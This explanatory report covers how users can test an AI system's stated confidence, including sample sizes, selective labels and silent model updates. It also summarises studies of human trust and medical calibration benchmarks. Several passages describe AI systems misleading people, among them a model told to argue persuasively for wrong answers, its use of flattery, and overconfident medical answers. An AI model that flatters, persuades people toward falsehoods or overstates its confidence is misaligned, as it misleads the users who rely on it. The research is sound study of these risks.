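Users can also discard an answer without checking it. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves that the best policy for accepting, discarding or checking answers has two confidence thresholds. In the example above, suppose discarding a right answer wastes $500. Discarding an answer with a 10% chance of being right then costs $50 on average, the same as a check. The user should discard answers below 10%, accept those above 99% and check everything in between. If a system states 99.5% confidence in every answer, a user following this policy accepts them all without checking.

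If the possible loss is so large that the user would not act on an unchecked answer at all, the calculation changes. A check is then valuable only because it may clear the answer for use. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which analyses this choice for AI agents that rely on stored information, shows that a perfectly reliable check is then worth buying when

c < (1 − p) × κ

where κ is the cost of not acting. If not acting costs $500 and the answer has a 90% chance of being right, the user should pay up to $450 for the check.

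All these rules need the true chance of error, but users often have only a claim about it. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) warns that optimistic messages about benchmark results can lead people to check an AI agent's work less often or not at all.

### How many answers expose a false 95%?

To test a claim of 95%, a user can check a random sample of the answers given at that confidence and count the errors. A calibrated system will sometimes have an unlucky run, and an overconfident one will sometimes have a lucky run. A common standard allows at most a 5% chance of rejecting a claim that is true and requires at least an 80% chance of rejecting one that is false. The usual approximation for the number of answers needed is

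n ≈ [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

where p₀ is the claimed share of right answers and p₁ is the true share. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80% requirements. If the true share is 85%, the numerator is 0.659 and the gap is 0.10, so n is about 44.

Exact calculations give somewhat larger numbers, partly because errors come in whole numbers.

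| True share of right answers | Approximate sample | Exact sample | Errors that reject the 95% claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 5 | 2 or more |
| 85% | 44 | 52 | 6 or more |
| 90% | 150 | 169 | 14 or more |

The first row shows that checking five answers is usually enough to find gross overconfidence. A system that is right 95% of the time has only a 2.3% chance of making two or more errors in five answers, while one that is right half the time has an 81% chance. A user of such a system, like the one in MIT News's example, would probably find the problem in an afternoon. A single error is enough to disprove a claim of 100%.

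Small gaps are much harder to find, because the required sample grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap. If 93% of the answers are actually correct, the user needs to check about 820 of them. *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (2024) proves that tests based on either of two more elaborate calibration measures need more data than inverse-square growth would require.

In the earlier example of a system that states 99.5% confidence but is right 90% of the time, checking 29 answers is enough to test the claim, and the user can reject it if two or more are wrong. At $50 each, the checks cost $1,450, slightly less than the expected loss from three unchecked answers.

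Confirming that a system deserves trust takes far more evidence than showing that it does not. After 20 right answers in a row, a user can be 95% confident only that the true accuracy is at least about 86%. To show that the error rate is below the 1% threshold, the user would need 299 right answers in a row, at a cost of $14,950. A user who stops checking after a few weeks of good results therefore usually has much weaker evidence than the decision requires.

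The numbers also hold only if errors are independent. Fifty answers about the same drug may all be wrong for the same reason, so they provide much less evidence than fifty answers about different drugs.

### Testing a range of confidence figures

Many systems state a different confidence for each answer, so a user who checks each confidence level separately will have few answers at each level. Even a perfectly calibrated system will then show some calibration error by chance. With 20 answers at 80% confidence, the gap between its confidence and accuracy would average about 7 points.

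*Classifier Calibration* (2021) describes a test that accounts for chance error. The tester keeps the stated confidence levels but simulates the outcomes, giving an answer stated at 80% confidence an 80% chance of being right in each simulation. Perhaps 1,000 simulations show how much error a perfectly calibrated system would produce by luck. In the survey's worked example, the measured error was 0.179, and only about 1.6% of the simulated errors were larger, which is good evidence against calibration.

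A test like this can still miss miscalibration. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) warns that sorting answers into a few wide confidence groups can make a system look better calibrated than it is, because opposite errors cancel within a group. *T-Cal* (2022) proves that no finite sample can reveal miscalibration if there is no limit on how sharply accuracy can vary between neighboring confidence values. Testing only answers with the same stated confidence, such as 95%, avoids both problems, but opposite errors on different kinds of case can still cancel out.

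### Errors that never come to light

Five checked answers, or even 52, is a small number for a hospital or bank. But users often do not learn which answers were right, and the answers they do learn about are not a random sample.

Suppose a system gives 200 answers at 95% confidence and 30 of them are wrong. Its true accuracy is 85%, so it is overconfident by 10 percentage points. If the user discovers only one in five of the errors, or six, the system appears to be right 97% of the time, and the user may conclude that it is underconfident.

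The error rate a user sees is the true error rate multiplied by the share of errors that surface. If one error in five surfaces, a system that is wrong 25% of the time appears to be wrong 5% of the time, so a stated confidence of 95% looks perfectly calibrated. Seeing more answers, even 2,000, would only make the user more certain of the wrong error rate.

Some outcomes become known too late to be useful, and others never become known because of a decision someone made. Researchers call the second situation the selective labels problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes it as a bias that arises when past decisions hide the true outcome of some cases. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) found examples in diagnosis, laboratory testing, credit repayment and financial auditing.

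A lender sees whether accepted applicants repay but never learns whether rejected applicants would have. Lenders can estimate the missing outcomes from those of accepted applicants, a method called reject inference, which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) develops further. In neurology, a treatment decision can make it impossible to know whether a patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' judgments of what would have happened in these cases, but acknowledges that these judgments are imperfect.

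### Why tested cases are a poor guide to untested ones

Medicine has an older name, verification bias, for a closely related problem. It arises when only some patients receive the definitive test and doctors choose them partly because of earlier results. This bias can exaggerate a system's accuracy, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) shows that it can even reverse the relationship between the system's scores and patients' risk.

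Their mechanism depends on information that doctors have and the model lacks. Suppose that 1,000 patients have normal heart tracings and 100 of them have a heart problem that tracings cannot show. Based on symptoms and blood tests, doctors send 60 of these 100 for an invasive test, along with 45 of the 900 healthy patients. The problem is then present in 57% of the 105 tested patients but only about 4% of the 895 untested patients. A model that learns from tested patients will therefore associate a normal tracing with high risk, which is wrong for untested patients.

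Schubert and colleagues trained three models on heart tracings from patients who had undergone cardiac catheterization, an invasive examination of the arteries. The models predicted which patients would need a stent or bypass surgery, with AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.77. Among patients who had not had the procedure, the models' scores predicted serious heart problems in the next 30 days with AUROCs between 0.38 and 0.48, which is worse than chance. The comparison is imperfect because the outcome being predicted differed between the two groups, and some serious heart problems have nothing to do with a missed diagnosis. These were also specialized models, not language models. But a hospital that judges any AI system only by the patients its doctors chose to test runs the same risk of missing poor performance among the rest.

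The result also weakens the case for reject inference, which assumes that accepted and rejected cases with the same recorded details would turn out alike. That assumption fails if loan officers, like the doctors, acted on information missing from the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that standard corrections often fail even when no such information is missing.

### How the choice of what to check distorts the record

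Users also create selective records by checking only the answers that look doubtful. If 30 of the user's 200 answers are wrong, the true error rate is 15%. But if the user checks only the 40 strangest and finds 15 errors, the system appears to be wrong 37.5% of the time, and the other 15 errors remain among the answers that looked fine. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes a similar point about automated monitoring: reviewing only the cases where the automatic judge and a human disagree measures problems that the monitoring has already found.

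In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) used simulations to test which performance measures become inaccurate when some outcomes are missing. They took a perfectly calibrated model with a true AUROC of 0.84 and hid some of the outcomes in different ways. When the chance of seeing an outcome depended only on the information available to the model, calibration estimates stayed accurate but discrimination estimates did not. The estimated AUROC was 0.68 when hard cases were more likely to be recorded and 0.91 when easy cases were.

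When the chance of seeing an outcome depended instead on the outcome itself, AUROC stayed at 0.84, but the perfectly calibrated model's probabilities appeared too high or too low. The 200-answer example is of this second type, because errors and right answers have different chances of becoming known.

A user who checks only answers with low stated confidence gets a fair estimate of calibration at low confidence, provided that nothing else affects which answers the user checks. However, the user learns almost nothing about answers given at 95% or 99% confidence, where overconfidence does the most damage.

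Corbin and colleagues studied models that warned doctors against ordering laboratory tests with predictable results. When doctors followed a warning, no test took place, so the easiest predictions disappeared from the record and the models' measured AUROC fell by up to 20%. As a remedy, the researchers propose withholding a small share of the warnings at random. In a simulation that withheld 5%, they counted each of those cases 20 times, once for itself and 19 times for similar cases without a result. The weighted estimates recovered the true AUROC.

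The same method works for checking answers. A user could check every doubtful answer and a random tenth of the confident ones, counting each checked confident answer ten times. The estimate becomes less precise as the random share shrinks. In the 200-answer example, a random sample of 52 would contain about eight errors on average, and six are enough to reject the claim of 95%. The sample would therefore probably reveal overconfidence that the user had missed in ordinary use of all 200 answers.

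### When the model changes

A track record describes the model that produced it, and providers can change that model without telling users. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested one dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and again a year later, with the same 5,400 requests each time. The model had to decide how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. Facchini measured nine effects of these differences and found that, taken together, they had changed significantly between the two tests. The change in any single effect did not pass the strictest statistical test, and Facchini could not tell whether OpenAI had replaced the model or changed how it ran. The study measured bias, not calibration, but it shows that a model's behavior can change while its name stays the same.

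Facchini also reviewed the documents of five model developers and one hosting company. They promised anywhere from no notice to six months' notice before retiring a model, and no contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced the change in a changelog, so a user who looked only at the model's responses would not have known.

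Users of chatbots know even less about which model they are using. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine model providers, seven of which also ran a chatbot. None of the seven disclosed which dated version its chatbot was using, and none of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that they were using the model described in the provider's published tests.

Model updates can hide moderate overconfidence indefinitely, but they do not prevent a user from finding gross overconfidence. Abraham and Bucknall report that the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" went through ten documented releases in 19 months, about one every two months. A user who checks five answers a week would need 34 weeks to collect the 169 answers needed to distinguish 95% accuracy from 90%, and the model would probably change about four times in that time. Distinguishing 95% from 50% takes five answers,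 which the user could check in one week.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed, although the name had not changed. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* reports that methods of estimating confidence that performed equally well on one version of a model could behave very differently on another. A user who has learned to subtract 20 points from a system's stated confidence therefore cannot assume that the same correction will work after an update.

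*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect when a model has been updated. The method repeatedly requests a single token and tests whether its average log probability has changed. It can detect a change as small as one additional training step, at about a thousandth of the cost of existing methods. But it works only where users can see token probabilities, and it doesn't show whether the model's confidence has become less reliable.

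To measure reliability again, a user has to check new answers. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of items with known answers and rerunning it whenever the provider or model version changes. The user then doesn't have to wait for new outcomes, but the results apply only to the kinds of question in the set.

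## Do people notice when an AI system is overconfident?

People rarely notice moderate overconfidence unless they learn which answers were right. In the experiments so far, volunteers who saw the outcome of each case adjusted their trust within a few dozen cases. Those who did not mostly took the system's confidence at face value, and some were as easily persuaded by an assistant that had been wrong every time as by one that had been right every time. They missed the overconfidence partly because the experiments gave them very few signs of it.

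### An AI that was right 70% of the time and claimed 80%

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, ran two online experiments, each with 126 people in three equal groups. Participants had to say whether each photograph they saw showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer with its confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was a script with fixed answers, and it was right 70% of the time in every group. Its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

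Participants first worked through ten photographs and then said whether the AI seemed underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They then worked through 30 more, which the researchers used to measure how people acted on the AI's advice. In the first experiment, participants never found out whether any answer was right.

Only 11 of the 42 people who used the overconfident AI (26%) recognized that it was overconfident. Guessing at random among the three options would have produced about 14 correct answers. Most thought its confidence was appropriate, and the group's trust ratings did not differ significantly from those of the group that used the calibrated version.

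The inflated confidence figures still affected people's decisions. People with the overconfident AI switched to its wrong answers at a rate of 41%, compared with 28% for those with the calibrated version, a difference of about one standard deviation. Their accuracy rose by 7.2 percentage points after they saw the advice, compared with 11.9 points in the calibrated group, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. People with an underconfident AI gained only 6.5 points because they passed up good advice.

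### Could anyone have noticed?

The low recognition rate is weak evidence about how observant people are, because participants saw only ten answers and were not told which were correct. Telling a system that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time takes about 110 scored answers, by the sample-size formula used earlier for a claim of 95%.

Knowing the AI's score would barely have helped people tell whether it was overconfident. It got seven of the ten photographs right, and a system that is right 80% of the time would get seven or fewer right in 32% of such runs. A score of exactly seven is only 1.3 times as likely from a 70% system as from an 80% one. An ideal observer who initially considered the two equally likely would end up 57% sure that the AI was the 70% system, and therefore overconfident.

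Without scores, participants could only compare the AI's answers with their own. Suppose the AI is right with probability a and the user with probability h, their errors are independent, and wrong answers fall equally on the two other cities. They then agree with probability

agreement = a × h + (1 − a) × (1 − h) / 2

People without AI help were right on 65.1% of the photographs. A user with that accuracy would agree with a system that is right 70% of the time on 50.8% of photographs, and with one that is right 80% of the time on 55.6%, a difference of half a photograph in ten. By the same sample-size formula, the user would need to compare about 675 answers to tell the two systems apart. The real number is probably lower, because someone who recognizes a famous bridge can tell whether the AI got that photograph right. It is still far more than ten, or the 40 photographs in the whole experiment.

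In Li and colleagues' first experiment, overconfidence of 10 points was too small for users to detect, but it removed about two fifths of the benefit they got from the advice. The experiment leaves open whether people would notice a much larger gap, such as when a system's stated confidence is 95% but it is right half the time.

### The cost of a warning

In the second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants before the ten practice photographs what kind of AI they had. Those with the overconfident version read that it was overconfident, had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds and ticked a box to confirm they understood. They then learned after each practice photograph whether their final answer was right, and at the end they saw how accurate they and the AI had been. They again received no feedback on the 30 photographs that followed.

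This time 31 of 42 people (74%) called the AI overconfident. They had just been told that it was, so the figure measures whether they believed and remembered the warning more than whether they could detect overconfidence themselves. Perhaps more surprisingly, the other 11 gave a different answer despite the warning.

The warning reduced the rate of switching to wrong advice from 41% to 32%, but it also made people less willing to accept right advice. Their average trust in the AI's predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, although the predictions were as accurate as before. The advice raised people's accuracy by 8.0 points with the warning and 7.2 points without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

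Li and colleagues report that the "disuse rate", which measures how often people rejected good advice, rose from 73% to 80%. These percentages match a count over all 21 photographs on which the AI was right, including those where the participant's own answer was already correct and there was no reason to change it. They therefore don't show that people ignored most of the good advice. Converting the published rates into photographs per person makes the trade-off easier to see.

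| Group | Switched to right advice | Right answers lost | Net gain over 30 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, no warning or feedback | 5.7 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| Overconfident, no warning or feedback | 5.6 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Calibrated, with description and feedback | 5.7 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Overconfident, with warning and feedback | 4.1 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

The losses are inferred from the difference between the other two columns, before rounding. People lost about 1.4 right answers each to overconfidence, because they gave up correct first answers for wrong advice. The warning prevented more than that loss, but it also led them to turn down about 1.5 pieces of good advice they would otherwise have taken.

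A user who subtracted 10 points from each confidence figure would have been in the same position as someone with the calibrated AI, and could have expected the same gain of almost four photographs. The warned users discounted the AI's advice by more than this. When it disagreed with them, they adopted its answer about 46% of the time, compared with 59% in the calibrated group of the same experiment. Li and colleagues suggest that people react to an overconfident AI as they would to an arrogant colleague and trust it less in general. The wording of the warning may also have contributed, because its example was an AI that gives 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one.

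The finding that warnings do not help is less certain than the finding that overconfidence does harm. It comes from comparing two separately recruited experiments, and the 95% confidence interval for the warning's effect on accuracy runs from a loss of about 2.4 points to a gain of about 4.0, which would have undone most of the damage. The second experiment also combined a warning, feedback on each answer and an overall score, so it is unclear which of them made people distrustful. A warning that gave the size of the overconfidence ("subtract 10 points") might have worked better, but neither experiment tested one.

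### Learning from outcomes

Ten cases with feedback may be too few. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 people 50 cases each and told them after each one whether they had judged the AI correctly. In each case, participants watched colored dots for one second, saw which color the AI picked as more numerous and how confident it was, and said whether the AI was right. The colors had equal numbers of dots, so participants could do well only by learning what the AI's confidence meant. They earned one cent for each correct judgment.

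The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four versions of the AI. Each version was right half the time, but they differed in how confident they were in right and wrong answers. In the overconfident version, right answers typically came with about 88% confidence and wrong ones with about 50%. The best strategy was to believe the AI only when its stated confidence was above about 75%. In the reversed version, the AI was more confident when it was wrong.

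| Pattern of confidence | Correct judgments, trials 1–10 | Correct judgments, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People with the overconfident AI started at little better than chance and ended as accurate as those with the standard version. At first they accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the end they accepted only 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones. They learned to reject bad advice without also rejecting good advice, unlike the warned users in the photograph experiment. Many people struggled only with the reversed pattern, where 44% of the group never got above 60% accuracy in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

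Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which people translate the AI's stated confidence c into their own estimate v of the chance that it is right:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly the person responds to differences in its confidence. Someone who takes every figure at face value has b = 0 and w = 1. After each trial, the person compares the estimate with the outcome g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts:

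new b = b + α × (g − v)

where α is a learning rate. The person adjusts w by a similar rule. In the overconfident condition, the estimated learning rate for b was 0.46 after the AI's errors and 0.29 after its right answers. Suppose a person thinks an answer is 80% likely to be right. If it turns out wrong, b falls by 0.46 × 0.8, or 0.37. If it turns out right, b rises by only 0.29 × 0.2, or 0.06. One confident mistake therefore outweighs about six confident successes. By the last trial, the average participant treated a stated 50% as a 13% chance of being right, down from 65% at the start.

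In this model, nobody can learn without knowing whether the answer was right (g). Users who never find out have to rely on their impression instead, and they will count a wrong answer as a success if it convinced them.

Participants learned quickly partly because the AI's confidence was so informative. The published distributions imply an AUROC of about 0.998, and an ideal observer would have been correct 97% of the time in judging whether the AI was right. Language models' confidence is much less informative, with an average AUROC of about 0.71 in the studies reviewed earlier. If the AI had always expressed the same certainty, practice could not have raised the accuracy of participants' judgments above 50%. *Learning to Trust* therefore shows only that people can learn to correct for miscalibrated confidence when that confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones.

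### When outcomes stay hidden

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*) directly tested whether people need feedback to learn whom to trust. They registered the hypotheses and designs of four experiments in advance. After exclusions, the experiments had 123, 128, 420 and 386 participants.

Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two options, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model for up to five minutes each and could change their answers. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as possible. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and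 the researchers measured how often it persuaded them.

Participants received the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second. The third randomly assigned participants to receive this feedback or not, to avoid other systematic differences between the two groups. It also made persuasion harder by ending with the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. Half the participants in the third experiment received a one-line hint from the AI instead of a conversation.

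| Experiment | Final question | Feedback | Persuaded by an assistant that had always been right | Persuaded by an assistant that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, conversation | Person unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2, conversation | Person unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3, conversation | Person sure and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3, conversation | Person sure and right | No | 38% | 48% |
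| 3, one-line hint | Person sure and right | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| 3, one-line hint | Person sure and right | No | 19% | 16% |

In the third experiment's conversations, the assistant's record made a difference of 46 points with feedback (an odds ratio of about 12 in the researchers' statistical model). Without feedback, the always-wrong assistant did slightly better, but the difference was not significant. Only 97 people took part in that comparison, so it could have missed a modest effect, but it is unlikely to have missed one as large as the effect with feedback.

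Even feedback did not fully protect people. In the first experiment, participants had watched the assistant fail four times in a row and rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. It still persuaded 61% of them on a question where they were unsure, compared with about 40% expected by chance. A general warning seems to have done little. The instructions in the first two experiments told everyone that the assistant might be wrong and that they should think critically, but the always-wrong assistant still persuaded 89% of those who received no feedback.

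Even an attentive participant could not have used agreement on the first four questions to tell an assistant that was always right from one that was always wrong. Jones and colleagues chose these questions so that each participant had confidently answered two correctly and two incorrectly. The assistant that was always right agreed with the two correct answers and disputed the two mistakes, while the one that was always wrong did the reverse, so both agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice. Agreement would have been almost as uninformative without this arrangement, because people got only 49% of the original questions right, about what they would get by guessing.

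The only clues left were in the arguments. People picked up some of these and resisted some of the false claims, but they did not conclude that the assistant was unreliable. In the first four questions of the third experiment's no-feedback conversations, the assistant persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for a right answer and 48% when it argued for a wrong one. In the second experiment, participants also rated the always-wrong assistant as mistaken more often than the always-right one, but this did not make them more skeptical on the final question.

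Older research found that people could sometimes judge human advisers without feedback, and Jones and colleagues had predicted the same here. In one experiment they cite, people estimated the dates of historical events. An adviser who dates the US Constitution to 1450 is obviously unreliable, even to someone who doesn't know the exact year. A wrong choice between two plausible options is harder to spot, and a language model can add a fluent argument for it. People are therefore more likely to notice errors unaided when the errors look absurd to them.

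The fourth experiment compared a language model with human advisers, all with feedback. In the first conversation, before either had a record, the model persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, while the humans persuaded 50%. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI systems starts high and is mostly lost through evidence of error rather than built up through success. A good record may still make the model more persuasive. In an exploratory comparison that kept the share of true claims equal, its persuasion rate rose from 74% in the first conversation to 90% after four right answers. Human advisers gained almost nothing from a good record, possibly because they often explained the right answer badly.

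These experiments test trust in a persuasive assistant more than calibration. The model was instructed to mislead people by arguing for assigned answers, and the design did not include confidence figures. An ordinary overconfident system makes unintended errors among many right answers. An assistant that is always wrong should be easier to spot than one that is wrong 30% of the time. People without feedback still followed the assistant that was always wrong, which suggests they would be less likely to notice smaller faults on questions they know little about.

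### What people read as confidence

In most conversations with a chatbot, people aren't shown a probability that an answer is right, so they have to judge the model's confidence from the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared that judgment with the model's token probabilities. They had 301 people read questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimate the probability that each answer was right. The multiple-choice questions came from school and professional exams and were answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2. The other questions were trivia, answered by a version of GPT-4o.

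With ordinary explanations, readers tended to overestimate the model's accuracy. The researchers compared the model's internal confidence with readers' confidence in two ways. The calibration gap is the difference in how closely each matches the model's accuracy, and the discrimination gap is the difference in how well each separates right answers from wrong ones.

A second round of experiments, with 179 of the participants, used nine versions of each answer, combining three explanation lengths with opening words that expressed low, medium or high confidence. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the extra text did not make the answers more accurate. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers matched the opening words to the model's internal confidence, so that a doubtful answer began with an expression of doubt, which shows that readers can use informative hedges.

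The overestimation is partly due to the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues selected questions to cover the full range of model confidence, which left accuracy between 50% and 63%. Readers who expected the model to do as well as it does on typical questions would have overestimated its accuracy for that reason alone. The choice of questions doesn't affect the result on length, because that result compares versions of the explanation. The remedy depends on token probabilities, which outside users usually cannot see.

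The experiments by Jones and colleagues also suggest that explaining an answer persuades people more than just stating it. In their third experiment, where the assistant always argued for a wrong answer at the end, conversations changed 42% of people's answers, while a bare statement of "the correct answer" changed 17%. Neither was hedged, so the difference came from the arguments and the exchange around them. Longer conversations were no more persuasive than shorter ones in the third and fourth experiments.

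They also classified the tactics used in all 3,563 conversations. The model was more likely to succeed when it flattered the participant (odds ratio 1.55), especially in its first message (2.49), and less likely to succeed when it appealed to authority (0.56). The tactics were not randomly assigned, so flattery may not have caused the success. Still, these results don't support the idea that people are swayed mainly by claims of expertise.

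### From volunteers to professionals

None of these experiments tested professionals at their own work. Li and colleagues, Li and Steyvers, and Steyvers and colleagues recruited volunteers online, as did Jones and colleagues for their fourth experiment. Jones and colleagues' first three experiments used psychology students at one American university. Doctors and lawyers differ from these participants in their knowledge, what they have at stake and the feedback they get on the job. Some of these differences could make overconfidence easier for them to notice, and others could make it harder.

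Users who know the subject should find it easier to tell a good system from a bad one. In the formula for agreement, a user who is only guessing will agree with both equally often. A user who is right 65% of the time needs about 675 unscored cases to tell a system that is 70% accurate from one that is 80% accurate, while an expert who is right 95% of the time needs about 140. Jones and colleagues found a similar pattern within conversations. Among people who were 50% confident in their own answer, the model was about equally persuasive whether it argued for the truth or a falsehood. Among those who were 90% confident, it was about 17 points more persuasive when it argued for the truth.

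But professionals have the most reason to consult an AI system on the cases they are least sure about, which are also the cases where they are least able to check its answers. On those cases, an expert who is right 95% of the time overall may do no better than the volunteers. Confidence is also an imperfect guide to knowledge. Of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong, although the researchers had chosen questions that people tend to get wrong.

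The direct evidence on expertise is weak. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more of those questions correctly, but they were no harder to persuade. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so this is little evidence about people with years of training. Participants who enjoyed effortful thinking more were harder to persuade, by about 4 points for each standard deviation. That effect is small compared with the 46-point difference between good and bad records with feedback.

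Higher stakes could improve or worsen how people use AI advice. Jones and colleagues did not pay participants for correct answers, so participants may have had little reason to argue back. Li and colleagues expect people to be more conservative in fields such as healthcare. More caution would protect against wrong advice, but the photograph experiment suggests it would also lead people to reject correct advice, which can be just as harmful in medicine.

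A professional who uses a system every day will see more than 110 answers within weeks, enough to detect a gap of 10 points if each answer gets a score. The 50 trials in *Learning to Trust* took about nine minutes, and each gave an immediate and unambiguous result. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when results come late or not at all, so the effect sizes from these experiments are a poor guide to what would happen in a hospital or a bank. Users' dependence on feedback is more likely to carry over, since it appeared with percentages, one-line hints and full conversations.

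## How reliable is stated confidence in medical use?

Doctors and patients cannot yet rely on a language model's stated confidence to decide which medical answers need checking. At least one recent model's average confidence on ordinary exam questions is close to its accuracy. But models still give confident wrong answers when a case is hard or information is missing, and the patient's later outcome often doesn't reveal the error.

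### From uniform certainty to better averages

In 2024, chatbots answering medical exam questions almost always stated high confidence. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Hamroun, 2025) reports a test in which nine models answered 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam and gave a confidence figure with each answer. The models typically stated between 90% and 100%, although their accuracy ranged from 56.5% to 89%. Stated confidence was also worse than token probabilities at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.68 compared with 0.71 to 0.87 (0.5 is chance).

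GPT-3.5 stated at least 98% confidence in 95% of its right answers and 91% of its wrong ones. A doctor who reviewed only the answers below that level would have found about one in eleven of the errors.

GPT-4o, the most accurate model, did better. It would get about 110 of 1,000 questions wrong. Using the best cutoff for its stated confidence, a doctor would have to review about 384 answers to find 81 of those errors. Using the best cutoff for token probability, the doctor would review only 283 and find 96. Both cutoffs were chosen and tested on the same questions, so they would probably do slightly worse on new ones. Hamroun left out Claude and Gemini because they did not provide token probabilities.

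In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (2025), Omar, Agbareia and colleagues tested twelve models on questions from licensing exams in five specialties. The models' average confidence was 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones. Even GPT-4o, which had one of the largest differences, averaged 64% when right and 59% when wrong.

By these figures, GPT-4o was underconfident, because it got 74% of the questions right. In Hamroun's test, the same model typically stated confidence of at least 90%. The two tests used different questions and also asked for confidence differently. Hamroun asked for one figure per answer, while Omar and colleagues made the models divide 100% among four options, so any doubt about another option lowered the figure for the chosen one. A hospital that asks for confidence differently from a published test may therefore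 see quite different figures from the same model.

By 2026, at least one model's average stated confidence was close to its accuracy. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. GPT-5 got 82.8% right and stated an average confidence of 80.9%, so it was slightly underconfident. It gave a wrong answer with high confidence on 3.4% of the questions, compared with 18.0% for GPT-4o.

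The researchers then added warnings that details might be missing. Even the strongest warning, which told the models to answer cautiously if uncertain, lowered GPT-5's average confidence by only 1.1 points and GPT-4o's by 1.4. The researchers interpret this as a failure to respond to uncertainty, but the warnings didn't change the medical content of the questions, so a model that could answer the original question had little reason to become less confident. The warnings also reduced GPT-4o's rate of highly confident wrong answers from 18.0% to 13.0%.

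### When the right answer is missing

In a second, harder experiment, Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Choosing that option counted as abstention, and any other choice was wrong.

| Model | Right answers, original questions | Stated confidence, original questions | Abstained when the right option was missing | Stated confidence when it was missing | Wrong with over 80% confidence when it was missing |
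|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 19.2% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 38.2% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 36.8% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 23.8% | 99.8% | 76.0% |

The table leaves out a fifth model, LLaMA-3-8B, because its published figures contradict each other.

GPT-5 abstained about half as often as GPT-4o but was less confident in its wrong answers. It stated more than 80% confidence in only 23% of them, compared with 69% for GPT-4o. A doctor who looked only at abstentions would judge GPT-5 the more dangerous model, but would be warned about most of its errors by also checking its confidence. Still, GPT-5's confidence fell by only 12 points when its share of acceptable answers fell by 64 points.

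This experiment imperfectly imitates missing clinical information. If a question asks for the first-choice drug for a condition and the researchers delete that drug from the options, the question itself is still complete, so a knowledgeable model might reject "insufficient information" as incorrect. The low abstention rates may therefore exaggerate the problem. The confidence figures are harder to explain this way, because a model that knew the missing answer should have had very little confidence in any of the remaining drugs.

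### Radiology cases with the option to say "I don't know"

RadLE 2.0 (short for "Radiology's Last Exam"), from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, tests more directly whether a model leaves a diagnosis to a person when it should. Sixteen models and a panel of radiologists worked on 200 cases. The models rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know". The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reported the results in July 2026.

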